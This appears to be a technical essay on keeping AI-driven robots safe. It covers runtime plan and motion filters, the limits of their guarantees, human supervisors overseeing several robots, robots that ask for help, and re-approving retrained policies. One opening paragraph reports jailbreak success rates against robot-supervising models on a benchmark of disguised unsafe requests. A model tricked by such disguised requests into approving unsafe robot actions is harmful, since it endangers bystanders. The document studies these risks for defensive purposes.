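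Developers can make models more resistant to misleading instructions. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of disguised unsafe requests. According to Infobae, Google measured resistance at 82% for ER 2 and 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the model that now supervises the robot's decisions. If resistance means the share of requests that fail to trick the model, the share that succeed fell from 18% to 0.5%. The test varies the requests but not the image quality, so a model that passes could still miss a hazard through a dirty lens.

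Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on how often robots meet hazards. If a fleet ran 360 episodes a day, as AutoRT did, and one scene in 100 contained a serious hazard, the fleet would meet 3.6 hazards a day. A model that misjudged 7.7% of them, the models' average error rate when naming injuries from text, would make about one mistake every four days. Most mistakes would injure nobody, because the robot might not touch the hazard and other limits would still apply. But this calculation uses the models' best score, and the error rate from camera images would probably be higher.

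The gap is much wider if the model has to meet the standard for a safety function. Suppose a robot works eight hours a day and meets one hazard in that time. Performance level d allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or

8 hours × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour = 8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hazard

The model could then miss at most one hazard in 125,000. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a tester would need about 375,000 representative scenes without an error to establish this with 95% confidence. A perfect score on the 319 written scenes would show only that the error rate is below about 1%.

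A model this unreliable can still make a robot safer if it is only allowed to tighten the robot's limits. Suppose the controller treats every object as sharp by default and speeds up when the model reports a sponge. If the object is a knife, the mistake exposes someone to a fast-moving blade. Suppose instead that the default speed is safe for blunt objects and the model can only slow the arm down. A missed knife then leaves the person no worse off than without the model, and a false alarm delays the task by a few seconds. The default speed still has to be acceptable for whatever the model misses, which is a reason to keep clearing knives out of the room.

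## Filters that correct plans and movements during operation

A runtime filter is software that keeps checking while the robot operates and corrects plans or movements that would be unsafe. A task filter checks a proposed task only once, before the robot moves, so it can't help if someone later puts a laptop in the arm's path. Unlike a safety-rated stop, which halts the robot and has an assessed failure rate, a runtime filter tries to let the task continue more safely. Its failure rate is usually unknown, so it is unclear whether it could legally count as a safety function.

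Some runtime filters check plans, which are lists of steps such as going to the kitchen and picking up a cup. Others check individual movement commands, which a robot may issue twenty times a second. A robot can use both kinds of filter. A language model can check a plan but is too slow to check every movement, so the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places plan checkers in a slow reasoning loop and motion filters in a fast control loop.

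### Checking a plan against formal rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks the plans a language model gives a robot. An engineer first gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's possible actions and a few rules in ordinary language. The team used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

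As the robot explores, it builds a map of the regions it can enter and the objects it has found. A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the rules and the map and works out what the rules forbid in this particular building. If the map contains a construction area, the model might write

G(!goto(construction_area))

Here G means "always" and ! means "not", so the robot must never go to the construction area. This notation, called linear temporal logic, can also express order in time. For a doorway that the robot may pass through but not block, the model could write

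G(goto(doorway) → F(!goto(doorway)))

where F means "at some point". Whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must eventually go somewhere else.

The rest of RoboGuard is conventional software. It translates the proposed plan into the same notation and checks the steps in order against the constraints. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the software leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the plan with one that does.

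The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They ran ten variants of each in three types of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per condition and more than 1,500 in total. In one condition, the robot executed unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% in the hardest condition. The team deliberately created conditions that led to unsafe plans, so 92.3% is not how often such a robot would normally execute them.

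RoboGuard did not reduce success on safe tasks, which was 100% with and without it. But the ten safe tasks in each setting were simple, such as finding a seat or counting chairs, so they don't show whether RoboGuard would wrongly block a harder case, such as bringing a knife to someone who is cooking.

A real wheeled robot carried out all 35 unsafe plans without RoboGuard and none with it. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the true share of unsafe plans carried out with RoboGuard could still be as high as 3/35, or about 9%.

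Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional software never lets through a plan that breaks the constraints it receives. The remaining failures therefore came from missing or unsuitable constraints. When the team stopped the language model from reasoning step by step before writing constraints, the share of unsafe plans executed in simulated offices rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The map also has to be accurate. In one run, RoboGuard had no constraint against hitting a person until the robot detected her and added her to the map, so it could not have protected someone the robot never detected.

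RoboGuard's test robot could only travel, map and inspect, whereas a robot with an arm can combine objects in many more ways. *HomeGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival checker based on a vision-language model, argues that rule-based systems struggle in cluttered rooms because scene descriptions are unreliable and there are too many possible interactions to write rules for. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a checker that also keeps a memory of recent actions and can block the next action or trigger replanning. This memory could help with hazards that develop over time, such as a burner the robot has left on.

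### Keeping a movement inside a safe set

A motion filter changes a commanded movement as little as possible to keep the robot within limits. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out an early version of the method with cars in mind. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set consists of all states in which h is at least zero. The filter then requires

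ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. This lets the robot approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly when it is close. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition stays inside.

Suppose an arm is moving straight towards someone who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. When the arm approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at the same speed, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes

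v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 2 per second and d = 0.8 metres, the highest permitted speed is

2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 m/s

If the policy commands 0.4 metres per second, the filter leaves the command alone, but it reduces a command of 1.0 to the cap of 0.6. The cap falls to 0.2 metres per second at a distance of 0.6 metres, and to zero at the 0.5-metre limit. An arm that always moved at the cap would use all but about 4 cm of its 30 cm margin in the first second, but would never quite reach the limit.

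In three dimensions, the filter can also steer the arm around an obstacle. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

Here u_policy is the movement the policy commanded and u is the movement the robot will make. The solution is the permitted movement closest to u_policy.

A larger α lets the robot approach faster but requires harder braking. An arm moving at the speed cap must decelerate at αv, which is 1.2 metres per second squared in this example. With α = 10, the cap at the same distance would be 3 metres per second, and the arm would need to brake at three times the acceleration of gravity. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, treats systems with limited motors separately for reasons like this.

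The condition also has to account for the person's movement. If she walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, the arm must retreat at 1.0 metre per second to keep the closing speed at 0.6. An arm that can't retreat can't meet the condition, so it still needs to stop at the separation distance calculated earlier, before she gets that close.

### Constraints that depend on what the robot carries

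A collision filter would allow an arm to hold a cup of water over a laptop, because nothing collides. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a motion filter that accounts for such hazards. The filter maps the scene in three dimensions, labels the objects, and then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each combination of held object, nearby object and position, such as water above a laptop.

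If the model classifies the combination as unsafe, the filter extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and keeps the cup out of that space. The model also determines whether the arm should approach the laptop more cautiously, with a lower α, and whether it should avoid tilting the cup.

The team tested the filter on a real arm that people controlled remotely, with 40 recorded movements for each method. For three of the test cases, the table gives the average share of time that the arm broke at least one constraint.

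| Held object and surroundings | No filter | Collision filter | Filter using scene understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge near books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water near a laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle near balloons and a paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the arm stayed within the constraints it was given, but not that those constraints covered every hazard. In a separate test with more than 50 correct constraints, the language model found 99% of them, though 40% of the constraints it proposed were wrong or unnecessary. When it had to list all the constraints in one answer, it found only 78%. The team adjusted the prompt until the model did well on this set, so it may miss more constraints in a new room.

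Unnecessary constraints are usually a smaller problem than missing ones, because they only make the arm take a detour. But each one reduces the space in which the arm may move, and in a crowded kitchen they may leave no permitted route.

The filter could also help fleets that collect data by teleoperation. In a user study, people moving bottles completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and broke no constraints. Without it, they completed 120 an hour and broke constraints 5% of the time. An operator still has to watch for moving objects, because Brunke and colleagues tested only scenes where nothing moved except the arm and the object it held.

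### Safety layers for vision-language-action models

Engineers can place a motion filter between a vision-language-action model and the robot's motors without retraining the model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and other software locates it with depth cameras. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres, and uses the barrier condition to keep the two apart.

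AEGIS more than halved collisions in 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects as obstacles. It also raised task success, partly because without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it needed.

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so its information becomes outdated if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracking every object throughout the episode. Its filter uses the parts of the image that most influence the policy to identify which object the robot is reaching for, and treats all the others as obstacles. In tests with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with this filter, 71% with a simpler filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start, and 76% with no filter. With stationary obstacles, the simpler filter did slightly better, though it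 had the advantage of exact position data from the simulator.

These two filters protect only the space around the gripper, so the robot's forearm can still knock something over. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one moving hazard. The table compares the three safety layers, all used with the vision-language-action model π0.5. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over four groups of tasks.

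| Safety layer | Obstacles | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The results come from simulations that used different obstacles and definitions of a collision, so small differences between rows mean little. Agarwal counted any movement of the hazard by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counts, collisions fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The AEGIS result seems reliable because Agarwal reran AEGIS with a different model naming the obstacles and measured collisions in 30.8% of episodes with stationary obstacles.

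There is less evidence from physical robots. On a small arm, Agarwal recorded contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

A collision in more than a quarter of episodes would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a person. The everyday rate would be lower, because the benchmarks put an obstacle near the robot's path in every episode. A robot working around people would still need its limits on force and speed.

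Corrections can also make the policy behave erratically. Hu and colleagues found that this sometimes happened after avoiding an obstacle, which could lift the arm higher than it usually went in the training data. On the longest tasks, AEGIS lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that applies the constraints while the model is generating its movements. The method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes on the same benchmark and completed 81.6% of tasks.

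### Training a policy to avoid harm

Developers can also train the model itself to behave more safely. Hu and colleagues give the example of SafeVLA, which builds safety constraints into reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards for good outcomes. As *SafeDojo* (2026) explains, the policy usually learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a measure of unsafe behavior, such as the number of collisions, within a limit.

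This limit normally applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out any particular collision. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, a policy that collides once in every 100 episodes meets it, even if every collision happens in the same narrow doorway.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a training method that estimates the states from which the robot can still stay safe. The policy learns to complete its task inside that region and to recover near the edge. The paper reports that safety costs were 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA across five benchmarks, and that task success was 13 percentage points higher.

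A policy trained to act safely can plan a whole movement around a hazard and needs no extra computation while the robot works. A filter can enforce a constraint that someone adds after training, such as keeping away from a newly delivered vase. They work well together because a safer policy needs fewer corrections. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found that more varied training data made policies safer but did not remove all their unsafe behaviour, which is a reason to keep the filter.

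### When the mathematical guarantee holds

Hu and colleagues present a proof that AEGIS prevents the gripper from hitting the obstacle, provided the system has identified the obstacle and enclosed it accurately. Collisions still occurred in 31.1% of their tests, which they attribute mainly to errors in perception and in some cases to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

A motion filter's guarantee holds only if the robot model and perception are correct, a safe action is available, and the constraints cover the harm. In an office corridor, a closed glass door that the robot's sensors miss tests these conditions, and so does a spill.

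**The filter needs a correct model of the robot** to predict how it will respond to a command. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that classical filters assume the robot's dynamics are known. Soapy water on the floor undermines this assumption because it reduces grip, but the glass door doesn't, because the wheels and motors work normally in front of it.

Suppose a wheeled robot uses the earlier settings and drives at 0.6 metres per second towards someone 0.8 metres away. If its wheels can slow it by only 0.5 metres per second squared on the wet floor, it needs

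0.6² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 0.36 m

to stop. It has a margin of only 0.30 metres, so it ends up 6 cm too close. With α = 4, the robot could have been travelling at 1.2 metres per second, and it would hit the person at 0.8 metres per second. An engineer can allow for this by choosing α for the most slippery floor the robot might cross, at the cost of slower work everywhere else.

The filter depends on correct perception, so a glass door can defeat it. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that laser light can pass through glass or reflect away from the sensor, while a camera mostly shows what is behind the pane or reflected in it. If the door is 0.8 metres ahead and the robot detects only a wall 4 metres behind it, the filter uses a distance of 4.8 metres. The speed cap is then 8.6 metres per second instead of 0.6, which is too high to restrict the robot, and the filter calculates that the robot is safe until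 it hits the glass.

*GlassGuard* uses camera images and nearby structural lines to locate glass panes. When engineers know the building, marking the glass as a forbidden zone on the robot's map is simpler.

A clear puddle can be just as hard to see, but people often put a warning sign beside one. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, which uses a vision-language model to infer that the floor around a wet-floor sign is unsafe. A motion filter then keeps the robot out of that area. CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods without this kind of reasoning. Because it can miss detections, it gives only a probability of staying safe. It still assumes that the robot identifies an unsafe area before entering it, which may not happen with a fresh spill that has no sign.

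*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a filter that simulates several movements proposed by the policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. On one set of tasks, a typical error of only about 3 mm in the positions of objects removed 70% of the filter's safety benefit.

A filter also needs a safe action to be available. At the glass door, the robot could stop, but the filter doesn't detect the need to. On the soapy floor, the robot may detect the person and brake as hard as it can, but still be unable to stop in time.

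Designers have to decide what the robot does when the filter finds no safe action. The filter by Park and colleagues triggers an emergency stop. The current version of Agarwal's filter lets the robot carry out the policy's original command and logs it, which leaves the robot unprotected when the danger may be greatest. Stopping is usually the better default if the robot is safe once stopped.

Choosing only among the policy's own suggestions makes this problem worse. Bolla found that in 43% of cases where the planned movement was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the policy was safe either. Adding simple fallback movements, such as lifting the arm, recovered most of the benefit, but the test used a perfect copy of the simulator, which a real robot doesn't have. Learned models were fairly good at detecting dangerous situations but barely better than chance at ranking the possible movements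 by safety.

A filter guards only against harms that its constraints cover. A rule to stay half a metre from every obstacle covers the glass door, so better perception would be enough to prevent that collision. Spills need further constraints. Brunke and colleagues' filter keeps a cup of water from passing over a laptop, but it might let the arm put the cup down beside the laptop. If someone then knocks the cup over, water can run across the table and under the laptop. This could happen even if the robot's model, perception and movements were all correct, because no constraint covered water spreading sideways. An engineer could add a wider forbidden zone around electronics, but the engineer or the language model would first have to think of this kind of spill.

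## One person supervising several robots

If a robot's filter has no constraint against a particular harm, such as coffee spreading under a laptop, a person nearby may still notice it. Engineers often call this safeguard human oversight, a phrase that covers three jobs: approving a task before the robot starts, watching the robot act, and intervening when something goes wrong. A person needs different information for each job and has very different amounts of time to do it.

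### Who did each job in AutoRT

| Job | Teleoperated episodes (4%) | Scripted and RT-2 episodes (96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the task | The teleoperator | The task filter |
| Watching | The teleoperator | A supervisor with the robots in sight, unless a barrier surrounded the workspace |
| Intervening | The teleoperator | The supervisor |

Ahn and colleagues describe a person checking the task only when that person was about to drive the robot. In the other 96% of episodes, the supervisor's job was to watch and intervene. One person supervised three to five mobile robots at once, or up to eight stationary robots, which were easier to watch because they moved within a smaller space.

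The line-of-sight rule required the robots to be where a supervisor could see them, but she could still be looking elsewhere, for example while resetting a scene. The team also wanted teleoperation to run at least as fast as it would with one person per robot, and accepted that the autonomous robots might get help less often. The staffing rule suggests that the same person often teleoperated one robot while supervising others. If so, nobody was watching the others closely while she was teleoperating, for example to fit a key into a lock.

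### How many robots one person can keep busy

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its effectiveness falls below a chosen minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Then

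fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can supervise, is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. By the time the operator has spent 30 seconds on each of the other four robots, 120 seconds have passed and the first one needs her again. The 1 in the formula counts the robot she is currently dealing with.

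Interaction time tends to increase with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations. If interaction time rises from 30 seconds to 40, the fan-out drops from five to four.

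Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, depends heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 in a search-and-rescue exercise, or 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that fan-out levelled off at about eight for Olsen and Wood's simulated robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve. AutoRT's three to five mobile robots per person falls within this range.

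An average can also hide moments when two robots need help together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one operator shared by ten robot arms, using timings from a single arm. On the most demanding of four tasks, handling a test tube, the arm needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation. Ten arms would therefore occupy the operator for

10 × 42 ÷ 1,365 = 30.8% of the time

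She seems to have plenty of time to spare. But if the arms need help independently of each other, the chance that at least one of the other nine already needs her when a request arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.031)⁹ ≈ 25%

About one request in four would have to wait. The paper states that its averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long a request can wait, and it proposes pausing only the robot that needs help. Pausing makes the wait harmless if the robot is safe when stopped, but a robot holding a pan over a flame isn't.

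### Why fan-out does not measure protection

Neglect time ends when a robot stops being productive, so fan-out doesn't account for how soon the robot could hurt someone. A robot carrying a knife briskly past a seated colleague is fully effective by this measure. If the operator instead asked how long she could safely ignore a robot that might hit someone within half a second, the same formula would give

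0.5 ÷ 30 + 1 ≈ 1.02

Even a person supervising only one robot, with a thumb on the stop button, could not reliably prevent a collision that develops in half a second. The arm in the earlier separation example takes 0.4 seconds to react and brake, which leaves the supervisor 0.1 seconds to notice the danger, decide to act and press the button.

With more robots, she is also less likely to be looking at the right one. Suppose she looks at each robot for five seconds in turn and never looks away. If a hazard is visible for T seconds and she has n robots, the chance that she sees any of it is

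(5 + T) ÷ 5n

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Robots supervised | Hazard visible for 0.5 s | Hazard visible for 10 s | Hazard visible for 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | 14% | 38% | 88% |

A sudden movement at the edge of her vision might draw her attention, which would raise these chances. But she might see only the last moment of a hazard, or look straight at it without recognising it.

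Slowing the robots makes each supervisor more productive and improves safety. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot can be left alone for longer because it takes longer to need help. It also gives the supervisor more time to react to a hazard. However, each robot collects less data.

### What supervisors notice, and how quickly

Supervising a reliable robot is hard partly because little happens. Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when there is rarely anything to report. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. A fleet operator would also want to know the takeover time, the time a person needs to regain control after an alert.

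The closest evidence comes from people supervising robots that explore and sometimes get stuck. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise Spot, a four-legged robot, from a map-based display and check images of objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned policy.

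| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | n/a | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The recovery times include the person's response and the robot's return to useful exploration, so the person's takeover time was shorter. The difference between 14 and 11 seconds was not statistically significant. The fixed rules raised an alert only after the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10, so about 25 seconds could pass between the start of such a problem and recovery. That delay is acceptable if a robot is stuck behind a rock, but far too long if it is pressing on someone's hand.

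Participants said they struggled to divide their attention between the robot and the images. They mostly noticed trouble when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already covered, none of which happens when a robot moves smoothly towards a hazard.

An earlier experiment led by the same researcher shows how easily people overlook this kind of failure. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a new destination on the map. In three tunnels the robot visibly got stuck. In the fourth it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake.

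Novices intervened earliest, but this produced no statistically significant increase in exploration over the robot working alone. The novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experienced operators' 6.8. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether she is ready to supervise several robots.

Experienced operators waited longer because they knew the robot often recovered by itself. This is good judgement in an empty tunnel, and these operators achieved the best coverage, but the same habit would delay the stop when people are nearby. It resembles complacency, but the experiment can't show complacency directly, because that would require a robot that works well long enough for operators to trust it and then fails. Ten-minute sessions with a robot that often needs help also can't show how well operators stay attentive over a quiet eight-hour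 shift. Both studies probably overestimate how attentive supervisors would be.

### Supervising from another building

Companies now sell home robots with remote supervision, so the supervisor no longer has the line of sight that AutoRT required. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the manufacturer 1X says its humanoid robot NEO comes with supervision by a remote expert for chores it can't yet do alone. The paper also cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. An operator who drives the robot throughout a chore gives it her full attention. The paper predicts that as the robot improves, remote experts will approve exceptions instead of doing the work, so each expert could cover more homes but would know less about what is happening in any one of them.

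The same paper reports a Figure AI test in 30 homes new to the robot, which completed 56% of whole tasks. Figure AI counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. This scoring is strict, but it combines safety interventions with ordinary failures, and an operator would need separate counts to decide how many people to employ.

Distance also adds delay. When people in Canada controlled robots in Japan, latency averaged about one second and sometimes rose higher, according to *From Canada to Japan* (2025). An arm moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 60 cm in that time, so a remote stop button can't replace a local one. If the connection fails, the robot should stop by itself in a state that is safe for that robot.

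Better equipment shortens the delay, but a person still struggles with fast events. *HuMiT* (2026) describes a low-latency system in which a humanoid copies its operator's movements. The humanoid caught a thrown ball in 2 of 10 attempts, while two slower systems never caught one. The paper attributes the remaining misses to differences between the operator's reach and the robot's, not to delay. These operators knew a ball was coming and controlled only one robot, so their task was much easier than noticing an unexpected danger while supervising five robots.

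Even a person who gives one robot her full attention can make dangerous mistakes. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tested a humanoid that an operator controlled through a virtual-reality headset as it worked beside electrical switches. In simulation, 5 of 9 runs ended safely without assistance, and all 9 did when a runtime filter corrected the operator's commands. The sample is small, but the result supports keeping motion filters running during teleoperation.

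### Whether a supervisor can make up for a leaky task filter

A fleet operator might accept a task filter that misses some unsuitable tasks, expecting a supervisor to catch them. AutoRT offers some support for this, since teleoperators rejected all 14 unsuitable tasks that its filter missed in one sample. In general, this works only if the supervisor sees what the robot is about to do, recognises the danger, and has the time, authority and means to stop the robot.

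AutoRT's teleoperators met all these conditions because they were approving tasks. They could see the instruction, the robot had not started carrying it out, and they could refuse. Someone watching an autonomous robot may not know its instruction. An arm reaching for a full mug looks the same whether the robot will put the mug on a tray or on a power strip. Having the robot announce its task would help, and would be easy because AutoRT's robots could already speak.

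How easily a supervisor recognises a hazard depends partly on the hazard. From across a room, she can see that a robot is holding scissors but not whether a mug is full. She may also hesitate to press the stop button if her employer judges her by the number of episodes her robots complete, so the employer should make clear that nobody will penalise her for an unnecessary stop.

| Hazard | Sees it | Recognises it | Has time | Can stop it |
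|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposal to cut paper with scissors, shown before the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot rolling slowly towards a staircase | If she looks | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Oil heating in a pan held by a stopped arm | If she looks | Probably | A few minutes | Only if she can reach the stove |
| A full mug on its way to a power strip | If she looks | Only if she knows it is full | A few seconds | Perhaps |
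| An arm swinging into a passer-by | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |

Only the first row reliably meets every condition. A supervisor is therefore a good second check on hazards visible in the proposal, and a useful one on hazards that develop slowly in plain view. She can't make up for a missing speed limit or separation sensor.

All 14 tasks that AutoRT's filter missed came from the inventive prompts written for teleoperation, so a person was always about to check them. This weakens the comparison with AutoRT. In that sample, the filter had no misses among the simpler tasks given to AutoRT's autonomous policies. Operators of a fleet with a more capable policy would want to run the inventive tasks autonomously, which would remove the person who caught the filter's mistakes.

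The operator could keep that check by having someone approve every task. At AutoRT's average of 360 episodes a day, spending ten seconds on each approval would take an hour a day. That seems a modest amount of time, but the work would also require staying alert through hundreds of mostly harmless proposals. The approver would need to see the camera image beside the instruction, because nobody can tell from "pick up the mug" what is in the mug.

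### Robots that ask for help

The robot could ask a person for help only when it is uncertain, rather than having them approve everything. If it asks before it moves, a slow answer usually delays the work rather than making it less safe, which is an important advantage over having the person watch. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one operator guided four robots in parallel as they planned how to push objects aside. In the worst case, twenty scenes would take 25 minutes of the operator's time instead of 100. The system waited an average of 15 seconds for her input, and the success rate fell slightly.

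*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language model that plans a robot's actions should ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model lists up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence score to each option.

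These confidence figures may be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for them using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The team collects N example scenes, labels the correct option in each, and computes

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option

The method sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To be right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenes, it sets the cutoff q to the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With N = 400 examples and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st score. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

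Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. A less accurate model produces a larger q, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples collected.

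In an office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers the plan, not the movements. In a sorting task with several steps, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. At AutoRT's average pace, a 67% rate would mean about 240 requests a day, or two hours of work if each took 30 seconds.

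The guarantee holds in these tests, but it was designed for completing tasks rather than preventing harm. A target of 85% allows 15% of plans to be wrong, and some of those could be harmful. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.90, only that option remains and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Ren and colleagues also assume that the written description includes the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly. A model can't be uncertain about scissors that the description leaves out. The new scenes must also resemble the examples, which is hard to ensure for a fleet that seeks out new situations.

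Later work improves the timing of requests but doesn't remove this weakness. In the Spot experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the learned policy raised fewer alerts than the fixed rules, and more of them led to useful help. But its reward was based on how much area the robot explored and didn't include harm to bystanders, so it learned to ask when a person could get the robot moving again. ASIMOV-Agentic tests safety-related requests for help, though a test score can't show how often a deployed robot will be confidently wrong.

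Requests may also change how people supervise. Most participants in the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues wanted the robot to ask for help, and participants in the Spot experiment said alerts reduced their need to monitor it continuously. This is welcome if the robot asks about most hazards, but risky if it doesn't. Suppose a supervisor who watches closely catches half of all slow hazards, but only a tenth once she relies on alerts. If the robot asks about 60% of hazards, she and the robot together catch

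0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%

If it asks about only 30%, they catch 37%, which is fewer than she caught by watching alone.

An operator can reduce this risk by requiring approval for some tasks, however confident the model is. Rules based on location are the most dependable because the robot can determine where it is without having to recognise objects. For example, the operator could let robots tidy an empty meeting room without approval but require a person to approve every task within reach of the kitchen stove.

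## Approving a robot that keeps learning

An operator who lets robots tidy an empty meeting room without approval relies on an earlier assessment of how those robots behave. But the fleet's purpose is to change how robots behave, so that assessment may become less accurate each time engineers train the policy on new data.

### What an approval covers

An approval applies to one combination of robot, software, tasks, objects and places. Suppose an assessor has approved a robot that clears empty paper cups from meeting tables. She measured its contact forces and saw that it drives round the table to reach cups on the far side. Four kinds of change could undermine her assessment even if the hardware stays the same. The first is a change to the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

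| Change | Example | What the assessor no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The robot leans across the table instead of driving round it | Where the arm will be when people are sitting there |
| New task | The robot also empties the bin | What it will lift, and how heavy that will be |
| New object | Someone leaves a glass carafe among the cups | Whether the gripper can hold it |
| New room | The robot moves to a cafeteria | Who may come near, including children |

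If a separate controller enforces a speed cap that is safe in every posture, retraining the policy does not affect the evidence for that cap. The assessor can therefore approve the outer limits and the policy separately, and repeat only the policy approval after retraining. However, new objects and rooms can make the outer limits unsafe too. A speed that is safe with a paper cup may be too high with a carafe that could break into sharp pieces.

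Some changes come from outside the fleet. If the task proposer runs on another company's servers, that company can replace the model overnight, and the robots will then receive different tasks. The operator should insist on a fixed version or reassess the task proposer after every replacement.

### Between releases or during operation

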